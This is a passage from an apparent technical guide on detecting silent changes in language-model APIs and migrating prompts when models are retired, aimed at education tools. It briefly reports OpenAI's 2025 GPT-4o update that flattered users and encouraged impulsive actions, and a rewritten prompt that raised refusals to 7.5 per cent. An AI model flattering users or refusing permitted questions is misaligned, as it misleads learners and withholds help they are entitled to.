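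Rewriting a grading model's instructions can shift its scores as much as replacing the model. When Li kept the same Gemini model but told it to choose the lower score when in doubt, its helpfulness ratings for chatbot replies fell by 15 per cent of the scale. This drop was more than twice as large as any change from switching to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a team should re-score its old output after editing the prompt as well as after upgrading the model.

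## Models that change while their name stays the same

A developer who knows an upgrade is coming can score an anchor set before and after it. But providers also change models, or how they run them, without changing the name, and then nobody at the education company knows to run the check.

### The prime-number test of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. A tool that used an alias could have moved from the March snapshot to the June one with no change to its own code.

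In one test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether numbers such as 17077 were prime and told it to think step by step. In the first version of their paper, they reported that its accuracy had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent in three months. Headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to call either model better or worse in general.

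Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A model that calls every number composite fails every question on a list of primes, however good or bad its arithmetic is. They argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability. Companies often retrain a model to change its behaviour, but they don't repeat the expensive first stage of training that gives it most of its abilities.

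Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and on this larger test GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. This seems to contradict the critics, because a March model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50 per cent. The results probably differed because the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which more than half are even and about 95 per cent have a prime factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with such small factors. The March version could probably recognise a composite only if it had a small factor.

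Both sides agree that the model stopped following the instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote out its working, in an average of 638 characters, while the June version answered in about four. The instruction raised accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent in March but made almost no difference in June.

A change like this can break a teaching tool. A student who asked the March version whether 17077 is prime would have seen how to find the square root, list the primes below it and try each one. The June version would have replied "No". Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March version usually listed the divisions without doing them, but a teacher could still have built a lesson on the method.

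A change in formatting can break a tool more abruptly. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code only and ran the output unedited. The share of programs that worked fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks used to display code on web pages. With the extra text removed, 70 per cent of the June programs worked. The code itself had improved, but an exercise checker that ran the output directly would have rejected 90 per cent of the June programs.

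In another test, GPT-4 had to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets. It complied 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June, when it consistently capitalised the first letter. A grading program that searched for "[yes]" would no longer have found it. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, a developer whose product has failed gains little from knowing that a different prompt would still produce the right answer.

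### An update that flattered users

OpenAI changed GPT-4o inside ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew the change within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

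OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update based on the positive results. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

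OpenAI did not describe any effect on schools, so we can only infer how the update affected feedback on student work. A custom GPT that a teacher had built in ChatGPT would probably have become more flattering, but a separate tool that called a dated snapshot probably would not, since OpenAI described the update as one to ChatGPT. If a student submitted an essay whose thesis merely repeated the question, the earlier version might have pointed this out and asked what the student actually thought. The flattering version might have praised the thesis for its clarity and moved on. The student would then have had less reason to revise, and might well have rated the feedback more highly.

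A tool that tracked only student satisfaction would therefore have recorded an improvement. Two canaries would have been more useful: a weak draft, to count how many problems the model mentions, and a message in which a student insists on a wrong answer. The team would have had to send both daily, because a check every Wednesday would have missed the whole episode.

### Faults in the machinery

A model can also give worse answers without being retrained. In August and early September 2025, three separate infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded some replies from its Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, which summarises the company's technical report, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

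Commenters in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, which made the service harder to keep consistent. The company acknowledged that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked them as resolved on 17 September. Willison quoted Anthropic's denial that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load.

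At the worst point, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that if 30 students had each sent one request to a tutor at that point, about five would have got a reply from the faulty part of the service. A programmer would probably recognise a stray character in a line of code as a glitch, but a beginner might spend an evening looking for their own mistake. A grading tool could have given two equally good essays different marks in the same hour.

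Faults of this kind are hard to catch with a single daily question. If each request has an independent 16 per cent chance of hitting the fault, and the fault always shows in the reply, one canary a day has a 16 per cent chance of revealing it. Ten canaries have a chance of

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 83 per cent.

The chance of detecting the fault is lower if it only sometimes spoils a reply. The chance also falls if the provider keeps sending one customer's requests to the same servers, because all ten canaries may then go to healthy servers.

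### One snapshot, opposite results

Dated snapshots are supposed to rule out changes to the model itself. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports an apparent exception. (This is Zewen Liu, not the Liu of the CS50 papers.)

Liu used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an LLM judge. A program answered tasks by choosing among 11 prompting styles, such as "solve step by step", and GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one. The program then became more likely to choose styles that won and less likely to choose those that lost. It worked through one kind of task and then another, and Liu measured how much the earlier tasks changed the final mix of styles. A score of 0 means no effect, and Liu counts anything above about 0.5 as substantial.

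In eight runs in May 2026, practising on text tasks first gave an average score of 1.18, and no run scored below 0.74. When Liu repeated the experiment in June under the same snapshot name, all eight runs scored exactly 0. Liu concluded that a silent update to the model was "the only plausible explanation".

Liu's paper includes no confirmation from OpenAI of such an update, and other explanations fit at least as well. Liu accessed GPT-4o through a proxy service, api2d, which could have sent the June requests to another model or altered their settings. Checking the model's name would not have revealed either change.

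Liu's follow-up also counts against a lasting update. On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment through a different service, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned, with averages between about 0.95 and 1.25. Liu reasonably takes this as evidence that the effect seen in May was real. But if OpenAI had permanently changed the snapshot by June, the new runs should have scored 0 too. A change to the snapshot could explain both results only if OpenAI had reversed it or served different versions to different customers.

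The exact zeros are suspicious because the program picks styles partly at random, so two rounds of practice should end with slightly different mixes even if the judge has no preferences. The software would record exactly 0 in every run if the mix never changed, for example because it couldn't read the judge's replies. Liu discarded another GPT-4o result, with zeros for both preference and accuracy, as a data artefact. Exact zeros also made up 83 per cent of the runs with Alibaba's qwen-plus and 97 per cent of those in which a DeepSeek model judged its own answers. A failure in the software or the proxy seems more likely than a silent update, though Liu's published results aren't enough to tell which occurred. A developer in the same position should read the raw replies and repeat the test directly with the provider before concluding that the model changed.

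### Comparing today's replies with last month's

Asking the model which version it is does not help. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually name their family or maker, but gave reliable technical details less than 5 per cent of the time. To detect a change, a developer has to save a baseline of the model's output while the tool is working well and compare later output with it.

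The first step is to choose the canaries and freeze them. Each should include the full system prompt, the settings and the student's message. Some canaries should be controls, with an answer so obvious that it shouldn't change between models. For an essay grader, a blank page would be a good control. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) had three snapshots of GPT-3.5 rate how harmful various claims were, including harmless control statements such as "A circle is round." Even on these controls, the average rating differed by about half a point between the first and last snapshots.

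Next, the developer sends each canary several times, both for the baseline and for every later check, because answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed. When Chen and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 version twice on an opinion survey, 3 to 7 per cent of its answers changed. Between the March and June versions, 27 per cent changed, which was clearly more than random variation.

A *two-sample test* then estimates how easily chance could produce the difference between the two sets of replies. One kind is the permutation test. Suppose five baseline replies to one canary are 40, 44, 47, 50 and 52 words long, and five new ones are 61, 63, 66, 70 and 72. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten replies "old" and the other five "new", and only two of them put the five shortest replies in one group and the five longest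 in the other. The probability of a difference this large by chance is therefore 2/252, or about 0.8 per cent.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text of two sets of replies, not just their length, by counting the positions at which pairs of replies have the same token. If replies match others from their own set more often than they match replies from the other set, the model has probably changed. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The alterations included hidden watermarks and *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money.

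Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them produced different text from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The researchers could generate reference replies themselves because Meta publishes its weights. Developers who use a closed model such as GPT-4o can only compare new replies with those they saved earlier.

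Programming and general-instruction prompts exposed more differences than prompts to continue a Wikipedia paragraph, so a tutor's canary prompts should probably resemble its students' questions. The test is worse at detecting subtle changes. Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, usually no more often than it raised false alarms.

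### Watching a single word

Before a model writes a word, it calculates a probability for every word it might write. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called *log probabilities*. With these, a developer can detect a shift in a word's probability from 60 to 55 per cent, which would otherwise require collecting many replies.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has changed by sending it the single letter "x" and asking for one token back. The log probabilities vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because the provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. The method therefore averages repeated readings and uses a permutation test to compare the averages. In trials on deliberately altered models, it could detect a single step of further training.

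They also checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was among the 19 services that OpenAI ran, which included the snapshot Liu later used. This supports OpenAI's promise to keep snapshots fixed, at least for the second half of 2025, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers set a very high threshold for an alarm and could have missed small changes. They did detect a change in a GPT-4o service on Azure whose name had no date, so Microsoft may simply have moved it to another snapshot.

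Many developers cannot use this method because their provider does not return log probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI offered log probabilities in March 2025 but Anthropic did not.

A newer method needs only the text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two first words are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie. If the model gives the two words scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the temperature is *T*, the ratio of their probabilities is

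*p*₁ / *p*₂ = e^((*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*).

Suppose a model gives two possible next words equal scores, and an update moves those scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split changes from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, which nobody would notice. At 0.01 it becomes 73–27, and at 0.001 the model picks the higher-scoring word almost every time.

Finding border inputs is mostly trial and error. The researchers sent short random prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They monitored five of these prompts, sampling each three times per check. If each prompt is evenly split between two words, its three samples agree a quarter of the time. All five prompts give unanimous answers in the same check only once in 4⁵ = 1,024 checks on average, so 15 one-word replies can give a fairly clear signal that the model has changed.

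Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One provider, Together AI, confirmed the cause of one change in its public changelog. On 29 January, it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model twice the size. A tool that used the old name would have kept working, but its replies would have come from the new model.

The methods differ greatly in cost. The table's yearly figures are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. *AUC* is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

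| Method | Source | What one check needs | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole replies | Gao and colleagues | 20–25 prompts, about 10 replies each | Under $1 per audit | 77% of typical alterations |
| The same method, run hourly | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 25 prompts, 10 replies each | $146 a year | AUC 0.67 |
| Log probabilities | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | One prompt, 10 one-token replies from each period | $0.14 a year | AUC 0.92 |
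| Border inputs | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 5 prompts, 3 one-token replies each | $2.20 a year | AUC 0.90 |

The first figure is not directly comparable with the others, because the later trials included much smaller changes. The last two rows also come from different sets of test models.

Border inputs don't work everywhere. The researchers found at least one on 78 per cent of the 131 services they searched. Some services hide a model's reasoning, including the first word it produces. The method also works best at the lowest temperature, a setting that Anthropic's newest service version no longer offers.

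Neither one-word method can show whether teaching has suffered. Both may flag a hardware change that no student would notice, and both could miss a change that affects only the length of replies. They are most useful as a cheap first check. If they detect a change, the team re-scores its anchor set or reruns its saved tutoring questions to see whether it matters.

### Simple counts and false alarms

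A tutor's developers might track simple features of its ordinary replies, such as their average length, the share with a code block, and how often the model refuses to help. This takes no special method and relates more directly to teaching. Tracking length would have revealed within minutes that GPT-4's answers about primes had fallen from 638 characters to four.

Smaller changes depend on traffic. Suppose a tutor normally puts code in 20 per cent of its replies and the rate rises to 25, as it did at CS50. With 2,000 replies a day, the standard error of the daily rate is

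√(0.20 × 0.80 / 2,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points,

so the rise is more than five standard errors and stands out on the first day. With 200 replies a day the standard error is 2.8 points, and the team would need about a week of data. A new assignment can also move the rate, so the team should make the same counts on its canaries.

As with essay scores, a fairly steady average can hide larger changes in individual results. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell by only about 4 percentage points between March and June, but 12 per cent of its answers changed.

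Tracking more measures catches more kinds of change but also produces more false alarms. Take a team that checks 20 measures every school day and investigates whenever one differs from the baseline at the usual 5 per cent level. If the model never changes and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

Over a 180-day school year the team would see about 180 false alarms, and would probably stop looking at them by October.

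The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Neumann and colleagues used it for 20 comparisons, which gave a threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 for each. With that threshold, the team's risk of a false alarm falls to about 5 per cent a day, or roughly nine alarms a year. To keep the risk at 5 per cent for the whole year, the team would have to divide by all 3,600 tests, for a threshold of about 0.000014.

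Stricter thresholds make real changes harder to detect. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same change, the team needs about 1.9 times as many replies at the daily threshold and 3.4 times as many at the yearly one. The team behind a small tool may do better to track three or four measures that the teachers who use it care about.

The team can also wait for a second day's result before it investigates. If the two days are independent, a measure that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time will do so on both days only 0.25 per cent of the time, which matches the Bonferroni threshold but delays the investigation by a day. For this to work, the baseline has to be much larger than a single day's sample. If the baseline happened to be ten unusually short replies, every later day would look too long, and a second alarm would confirm nothing. OpenAI's flattering update was live for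 only a few days, and waiting would have used up a good part of them, so a team whose tool has young or vulnerable users might prefer to accept more false alarms.

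## Rewriting prompts for a new model at Tursio

When a model has changed or soon will, developers may have to rewrite their tool's prompts for the new model, a process called *prompt migration*. Tripathi and colleagues documented a full migration at Tursio, whose search tool lets office staff question business databases in plain English. This tool is easier to test than a tutor because a database query usually either returns the right records or doesn't.

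Suppose a manager types "List employees having more than 5 tasks over last two months". Tursio's tool uses a language model to turn parts of the request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It has to work out which rows to keep, how to group them and how to sort them. Each question takes 33 model calls on average.

Tursio built the tool on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.5-preview too, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

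Many developers don't prepare this carefully. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied code changes on GitHub that moved software off retired models, and estimated that 82 per cent came after the shutdown date. Only 8 per cent of the changes modified a prompt, and 4.5 per cent mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, though some developers may have run tests without saying so. Error-handling code sometimes hid the failure, as in one program where breed identification always returned "Golden Retriever". A grader with similar code could give every essay the same default mark.

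### What the old prompts got wrong

Tursio already had a *regression test suite*, a set of cases that the tool handles correctly and developers rerun after each change. The same prompts passed 100 per cent of these tests on GPT-4-32k, 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview.

Both newer models invented column names and left out filters that the question implied. They also mistook a column called TIMES_LATE, apparently a count of late payments, for a date or time. GPT-4.1 often failed to sort results by date when a user asked about a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned its answer in the wrong format or added a remark such as "could not find", which the rest of the software couldn't read.

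A failure rate of 2 per cent may be worse than it sounds. Tripathi and colleagues don't say whether each test covered one model call or a whole question. If 2 per cent of individual calls failed, independently of one another, the share of questions with at least one failed call would be

1 − 0.98³³ ≈ 49 per cent.

If each test covered a whole question, the share would be 2 per cent. A team whose tutor makes several model calls per reply should therefore test complete replies as well as the separate steps.

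### Rules that the old model had inferred

One of Tursio's prompts extracts filters, the conditions that decide which rows to keep. Tripathi and colleagues published a simplified version of the old prompt and its replacement:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | No rule | A list in square brackets, separated by commas; an empty list if there are no filters |
| Column names | Underscores, no quotation marks | The same |
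| Columns the user doesn't name | No rule | Infer them |
| Values | No rule | Keep the user's words, apart from obvious typing errors |
| Filters the user only implies | No rule | Infer them from the most similar question |

Both versions also include worked examples. In one, the user asks for details of "males after 2009" without saying what happened after 2009, and the correct filter compares the year with the registration date. GPT-4-32k inferred such columns without a rule telling it to, but the more literal GPT-4.1 tends to need one. The new rule, "Infer implicit columns", makes clear that this is part of the task, though it doesn't explain how to do it.

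The worked examples need checking too. Two examples in the new prompt contain a request for records between 2018 and 2009, and their sample answers keep the dates in that order. Those filters would find nothing, because no date is both after 2018 and before 2009. A model that copies examples closely might produce the same impossible range when a user reverses the dates.

A team can make a tutor's prompt explicit in the same way. "Do not write the student's program for them" could become "Do not supply a corrected line, even a single one, until the student has proposed a change". This makes prompts longer, and Tursio's grew from a few lines to a page. CS50's staff suspected instruction dilution, so the team should check that each new rule doesn't weaken the others.

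### The migration loop

Tursio's regression tests covered what customers were already asking, which was too narrow to show whether a new model was ready. The company therefore built a separate *migration testbed* of 110 questions, drawn from hundreds of real workloads, with three levels of difficulty:

- Easy questions state what they want, such as "Show top 3 city by lineitem count before Dec 2003".
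- Moderate questions reword the easy ones, and include some that the tool had previously got wrong.
- Hard questions leave something unstated or use more natural wording. They include earlier tests that failed when the model changed.

For each new model, the developers then follow five steps:

1. Run the testbed on the new model to find the tasks that fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks.
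3. Use the provider's prompting guide to decide what to change.
4. Run the testbed again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every question passes.
5. Run the regression suite. If anything fails, add similar questions to the testbed and start again.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. Tripathi and colleagues say the loop cuts this to a couple of weeks, though people still have to check that the test questions make sense.

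### A perfect score on familiar questions

With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 100 per cent of the tests, which shows that the developers could fix the known faults without changing the model. The score is weaker evidence of how well the prompts would work on new questions, because the developers revised them after seeing which tests failed and repeated this until every test passed.

The usual safeguard is to hold back some questions until the prompt is finished. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, using 60 per cent of their examples to develop prompts, 20 per cent to check them and the last 20 per cent for a final test.

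Even a perfect score on unseen questions leaves some doubt. If a tool answers 110 new questions without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/110) ≈ 2.7 per cent

at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This is the same failure rate that the old prompts had on GPT-4.5-preview.

Each question also needs several runs, because a question that the new model gets wrong one time in five will usually pass a single run.

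Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, described these difficulties early on. They tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments on five OpenAI models, using two sets of comments. Accuracy fell in 58.8 per cent of the combinations of prompt and model update. The best prompt also changed. On one set of comments, a detailed description of toxicity worked best until the newest model, where a short instruction with two examples was 8.7 percentage points more accurate.

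In ordinary software testing, any new failure counts as a bug, but Ma and colleagues found that 10.9 per cent of predictions went from right to wrong across updates. They recommend setting a limit for each *slice*, a group of similar cases, instead of requiring every case to pass. In one dataset, 90 per cent of the regressions involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5 per cent of the data. A tutoring team could use separate slices for beginners' questions, debugging and students who ask for the answer. Ma and colleagues also recommend recording the prompt version with the model version, and allowing for random variation.

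More recent models show the same pattern. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 public test items 50 times each on three OpenAI models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but pass rates on 8.3 per cent of its items fell reliably, by at least 20 percentage points.

The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on that test by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial formatting differences. In a case like this, a developer may be able to leave the prompt alone and make the software more tolerant of small variations.

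Software can also help people compare the replies. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for finding differences between an old and a new model. People who used it found twice as many errors as people who evaluated the models by hand.

### Which tests suit a tutor or grader

Parts of an educational tool can use Tursio's method almost unchanged, but its open-ended replies need a different kind of test:

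| What to test | Example | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | A grader returns five scores and a comment | Software reads the reply without an error |
| Rubric fields | Each ENEM score is a multiple of 40, from 0 to 200 | A fixed rule |
| Answer check | A student expands 3(*x* + 4) to 3*x* + 4 | The tool marks it wrong |
| Hint | A student asks why a function returns 0 | Several criteria, some needing judgement |

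Passing the rubric-field test shows only that the scores are valid. A grader could pass it every time and still mark 133 points lower than its predecessor, so it also needs to be tested on the anchor set.

A good hint can be worded in more than one way. *FlexEval* (Christie, Moreau-Pernet and colleagues, July 2024) presents a free tool for testing educational chatbots that takes this into account. Developers save conversations that went badly, send them to a new version of the chatbot and score its next reply. They can also score finished conversations from a live tool. FlexEval runs on the developer's own computer, so student conversations stay there unless the developer chooses to use an outside model.

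It accepts criteria written as short programs, which measure features such as length and reading difficulty, or as rubrics, which an LLM judge applies. In one demonstration, Christie and colleagues gave several models the openings of conversations that had led other chatbots to say harmful things. A judge then graded each reply from A to F on whether it went along with a harmful statement.

The same approach works for the student whose `largest` function returned 0 for a list of negative numbers. A short program could check that the reply doesn't contain `numbers[0]`, stays under 60 words and includes a question. The old model's reply passes all three checks, while the new model's fails two because it contains the corrected line and doesn't include a question.

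These checks are fast and do not drift, but a reply can pass them and still give away the fix. For example, "Start with the first number in the list instead" reveals the fix without using the forbidden code. The team therefore also needs a rubric question such as "Does the reply direct attention to the starting value without saying what it should be?" A judge could accept many different hints under this question, including "What would your function return for a list containing only −3?"

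The standard for passing has to change as well. If the old model gave acceptable hints 90 per cent of the time, the team could require the new model to do at least as well on each slice over repeated runs. Christie and colleagues also advise developers to validate their rubrics before relying on them.

### Letting software rewrite the prompt

Tripathi and colleagues suggest that a language model could do some of the rewriting. Other researchers have tried this, with mixed results.

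*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first uses software to find good prompts for both the old and the new model on 54 practice programming tasks. GPT-5 then compares each pair of prompts, summarises how they differ, and uses the summary to adapt a prompt for a new task.

Amazon's method leaves the task description alone and searches for a better layout and better formatting instructions. Venkataraman and colleagues found that task descriptions carried over well between models, while output rules often needed changes. They tested this on extracting product details, such as a shirt's colour, which have correct answers. An instruction to "give a small hint" may not carry over as reliably.

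*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service tool that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team tried rewriting the prompt by hand, with an Amazon tool, and with DSPy, a programming library that can search for the instructions and examples that score best on a set of test cases.

| Source | Task and new model | Rewriting method | Old prompt to rewritten prompt |
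|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Competition programming, o3 | PromptBridge | 48.6% to 56.4% correct |
| Wang and colleagues | Competition programming, o3 | GPT-5 improves the prompt directly | 48.6% to 31.9% correct |
| Wang and colleagues | Simple programs, Llama 3.1 70B | GEPA, another prompt optimiser | 68.7% to 36.0% correct |
| Venkataraman and colleagues | Product details, Amazon Nova Lite | Automatic translation, text only | 75.1 to 76.5 on F1, an accuracy score out of 100 |
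| Casey and colleagues | Public question set, Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Amazon's tool | 3.3 points fewer correct |
| Casey and colleagues | Company's own questions, Amazon Nova 2 Lite | DSPy | 8.0 points more correct |

Amazon's result was close to the 76.6 that experts achieved by hand, and automation cut the work from about 60 person-days per model to two. However, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rewritten text prompt raised the F1 score by only about half a point and more than tripled the cost of each request.

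With the DSPy prompt, however, the tool declined to answer 7.5 per cent of questions, up from 2.1 per cent, and the prompt brought no gain on the public questions. Casey and colleagues concluded that none of their rewritten prompts was clearly better overall. With the old prompt, Nova 2 Lite already answered more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku had.

PromptBridge did better than the other automatic methods on most of the programming tasks. But when the researchers switched only the planning program in a system of four cooperating programs to Llama, the system solved fewer problems with PromptBridge's prompt (87.2 per cent) than with the old one (92.1 per cent). Nearly all the tests involved programming. On a travel-planning test, PromptBridge raised the number of fully acceptable plans from one to four out of 180 (0.56 to 2.22 per cent).

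Wang and colleagues also measure something different from a regression. They compare the old prompt with the best prompt they could find for the new model:

gap = new model's score with the old prompt − new model's score with its own best prompt.

A tool can have a large gap and still improve after an upgrade. GPT-4o solved 5.5 per cent of competition programming problems, and o3 solved 48.6 per cent with the same prompt. A team that only wants to avoid regressions may not need to rewrite its prompts.

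In studies that took a prompt tuned for one model and reused it on another, the effects were small and inconsistent. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the reused prompt helped in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average accuracy change of −1.4 per cent on a reasoning test. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts made for the model itself produced an average gain of 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 for prompts made for other models. Tuning prompts for the new model therefore seems worth trying, but the benefit is likely to be modest.

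Automatic rewriting is riskier for a tutor because the software optimises the prompt for whatever score the team chooses. If the score counts how often students fix their program on the next attempt, a prompt that makes the tutor reveal the fix will probably score highest. A rewrite can also lose what the author wanted. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an image-generation experiment in which GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without telling them, which cut the benefit of a better image model by 58 per cent.

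A tutoring team should therefore include its graded teaching criteria in the score and have teachers read the rewritten prompt's replies to unseen questions. It should also run the old prompt on the new model for comparison. A useful rule from Amazon's procedure is to keep the last prompt that worked if the rewritten one fails the format checks or scores noticeably worse.

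## Keeping the model or its feedback fixed

A developer who doesn't want to rewrite prompts for every new model can try to avoid the provider's upgrades by keeping a copy of the model or by preparing feedback before students need it. Companies that train models can also train a new version to preserve what the old one got right.

### A private copy of the model

The weights in a saved copy of an open-weight model do not change. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded a model and, if possible, to store a copy, because the publisher may later update or withdraw it. A developer should also save the system prompt, the settings and the exact version of the software that runs the model.

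The copy has to run on a machine the developer controls. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company gives much weaker protection, because the company can alter the model or replace it under the same name, as Together AI did.

A model with fixed weights can still give different replies to the same prompt, even on the developer's own machine, partly because computers round the result of each calculation. For example, if a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Different processors and software versions may add the same numbers in a different order. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the reply.

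A private copy also keeps the model's faults. A lecturer who saved a copy of gpt-oss-120b would be protected from an upgrade but would still get the inconsistent marks that Zhou and colleagues found.

The hardware depends mainly on the size of the model. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes of memory, and 120 billion at half a byte each take up 60. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, ran models with 7 to 9 billion weights on a single data-centre graphics processor. If such a processor cost $2 an hour to rent, a year would cost

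$2 × 24 × 365 = $17,520.

CS50 reported that a year's use of OpenAI's models cost $1.50 per student. At that rate, the same money would cover about 11,700 students and give them a more capable model. A private copy is therefore expensive for a single course, and its processor sits idle in the holidays and may be too slow the night before a deadline. It may still suit a university that already has the hardware.

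The developer also takes over the provider's security work. Installing a security patch may change the model's output, while leaving the software unpatched may expose students' conversations. The developer should install the patch and then re-score the anchor set.

Keeping an old model can also mean missing improvements, but this depends on the task and the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well passages of text answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. With a prompt that asked for the grade directly, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 matched the human grade on 58 per cent of one set of passages, its successor Qwen 3 on 43 per cent, and Qwen 3.5 on 36 per cent. With a second prompt, which had the model rate each passage against a list of questions, Qwen 3.5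 matched 56 per cent and Qwen 2.5 matched 48 per cent. A team that kept Qwen 2.5 would therefore have avoided a decline with the first prompt but missed an improvement with the second. It would still have had to test the new models to find out which applied, but without a shutdown date to meet.

### Feedback written in advance

If a tool stores its feedback as finished text, an upgrade can't change what the student reads. This works when the developer can predict both the question and the likely mistakes. In *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing*, Worden and Heffernan give the example of a bakery that used 560 kg of sugar last month and 30 per cent more this month. This month's total is 728 kg. A student who types 168 has found the increase but forgotten to add it, while one who types 590 has added 30 kg instead of 30 per cent. The tool can store a message for each wrong answer and choose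 between them with a simple rule.

A modest number of feedback messages can cover many wrong answers. *Can Large Language Models Replicate ITS Feedback on Open-Ended Math Questions?* (2024) describes 100 word problems from a large tutoring system, each with the equation of a line as its answer. Educators had identified 11 common errors, such as swapping the slope and the intercept, and the system had a message for each error on each problem, or 1,100 in all. These covered 26,845 different wrong answers, about 24 per message.

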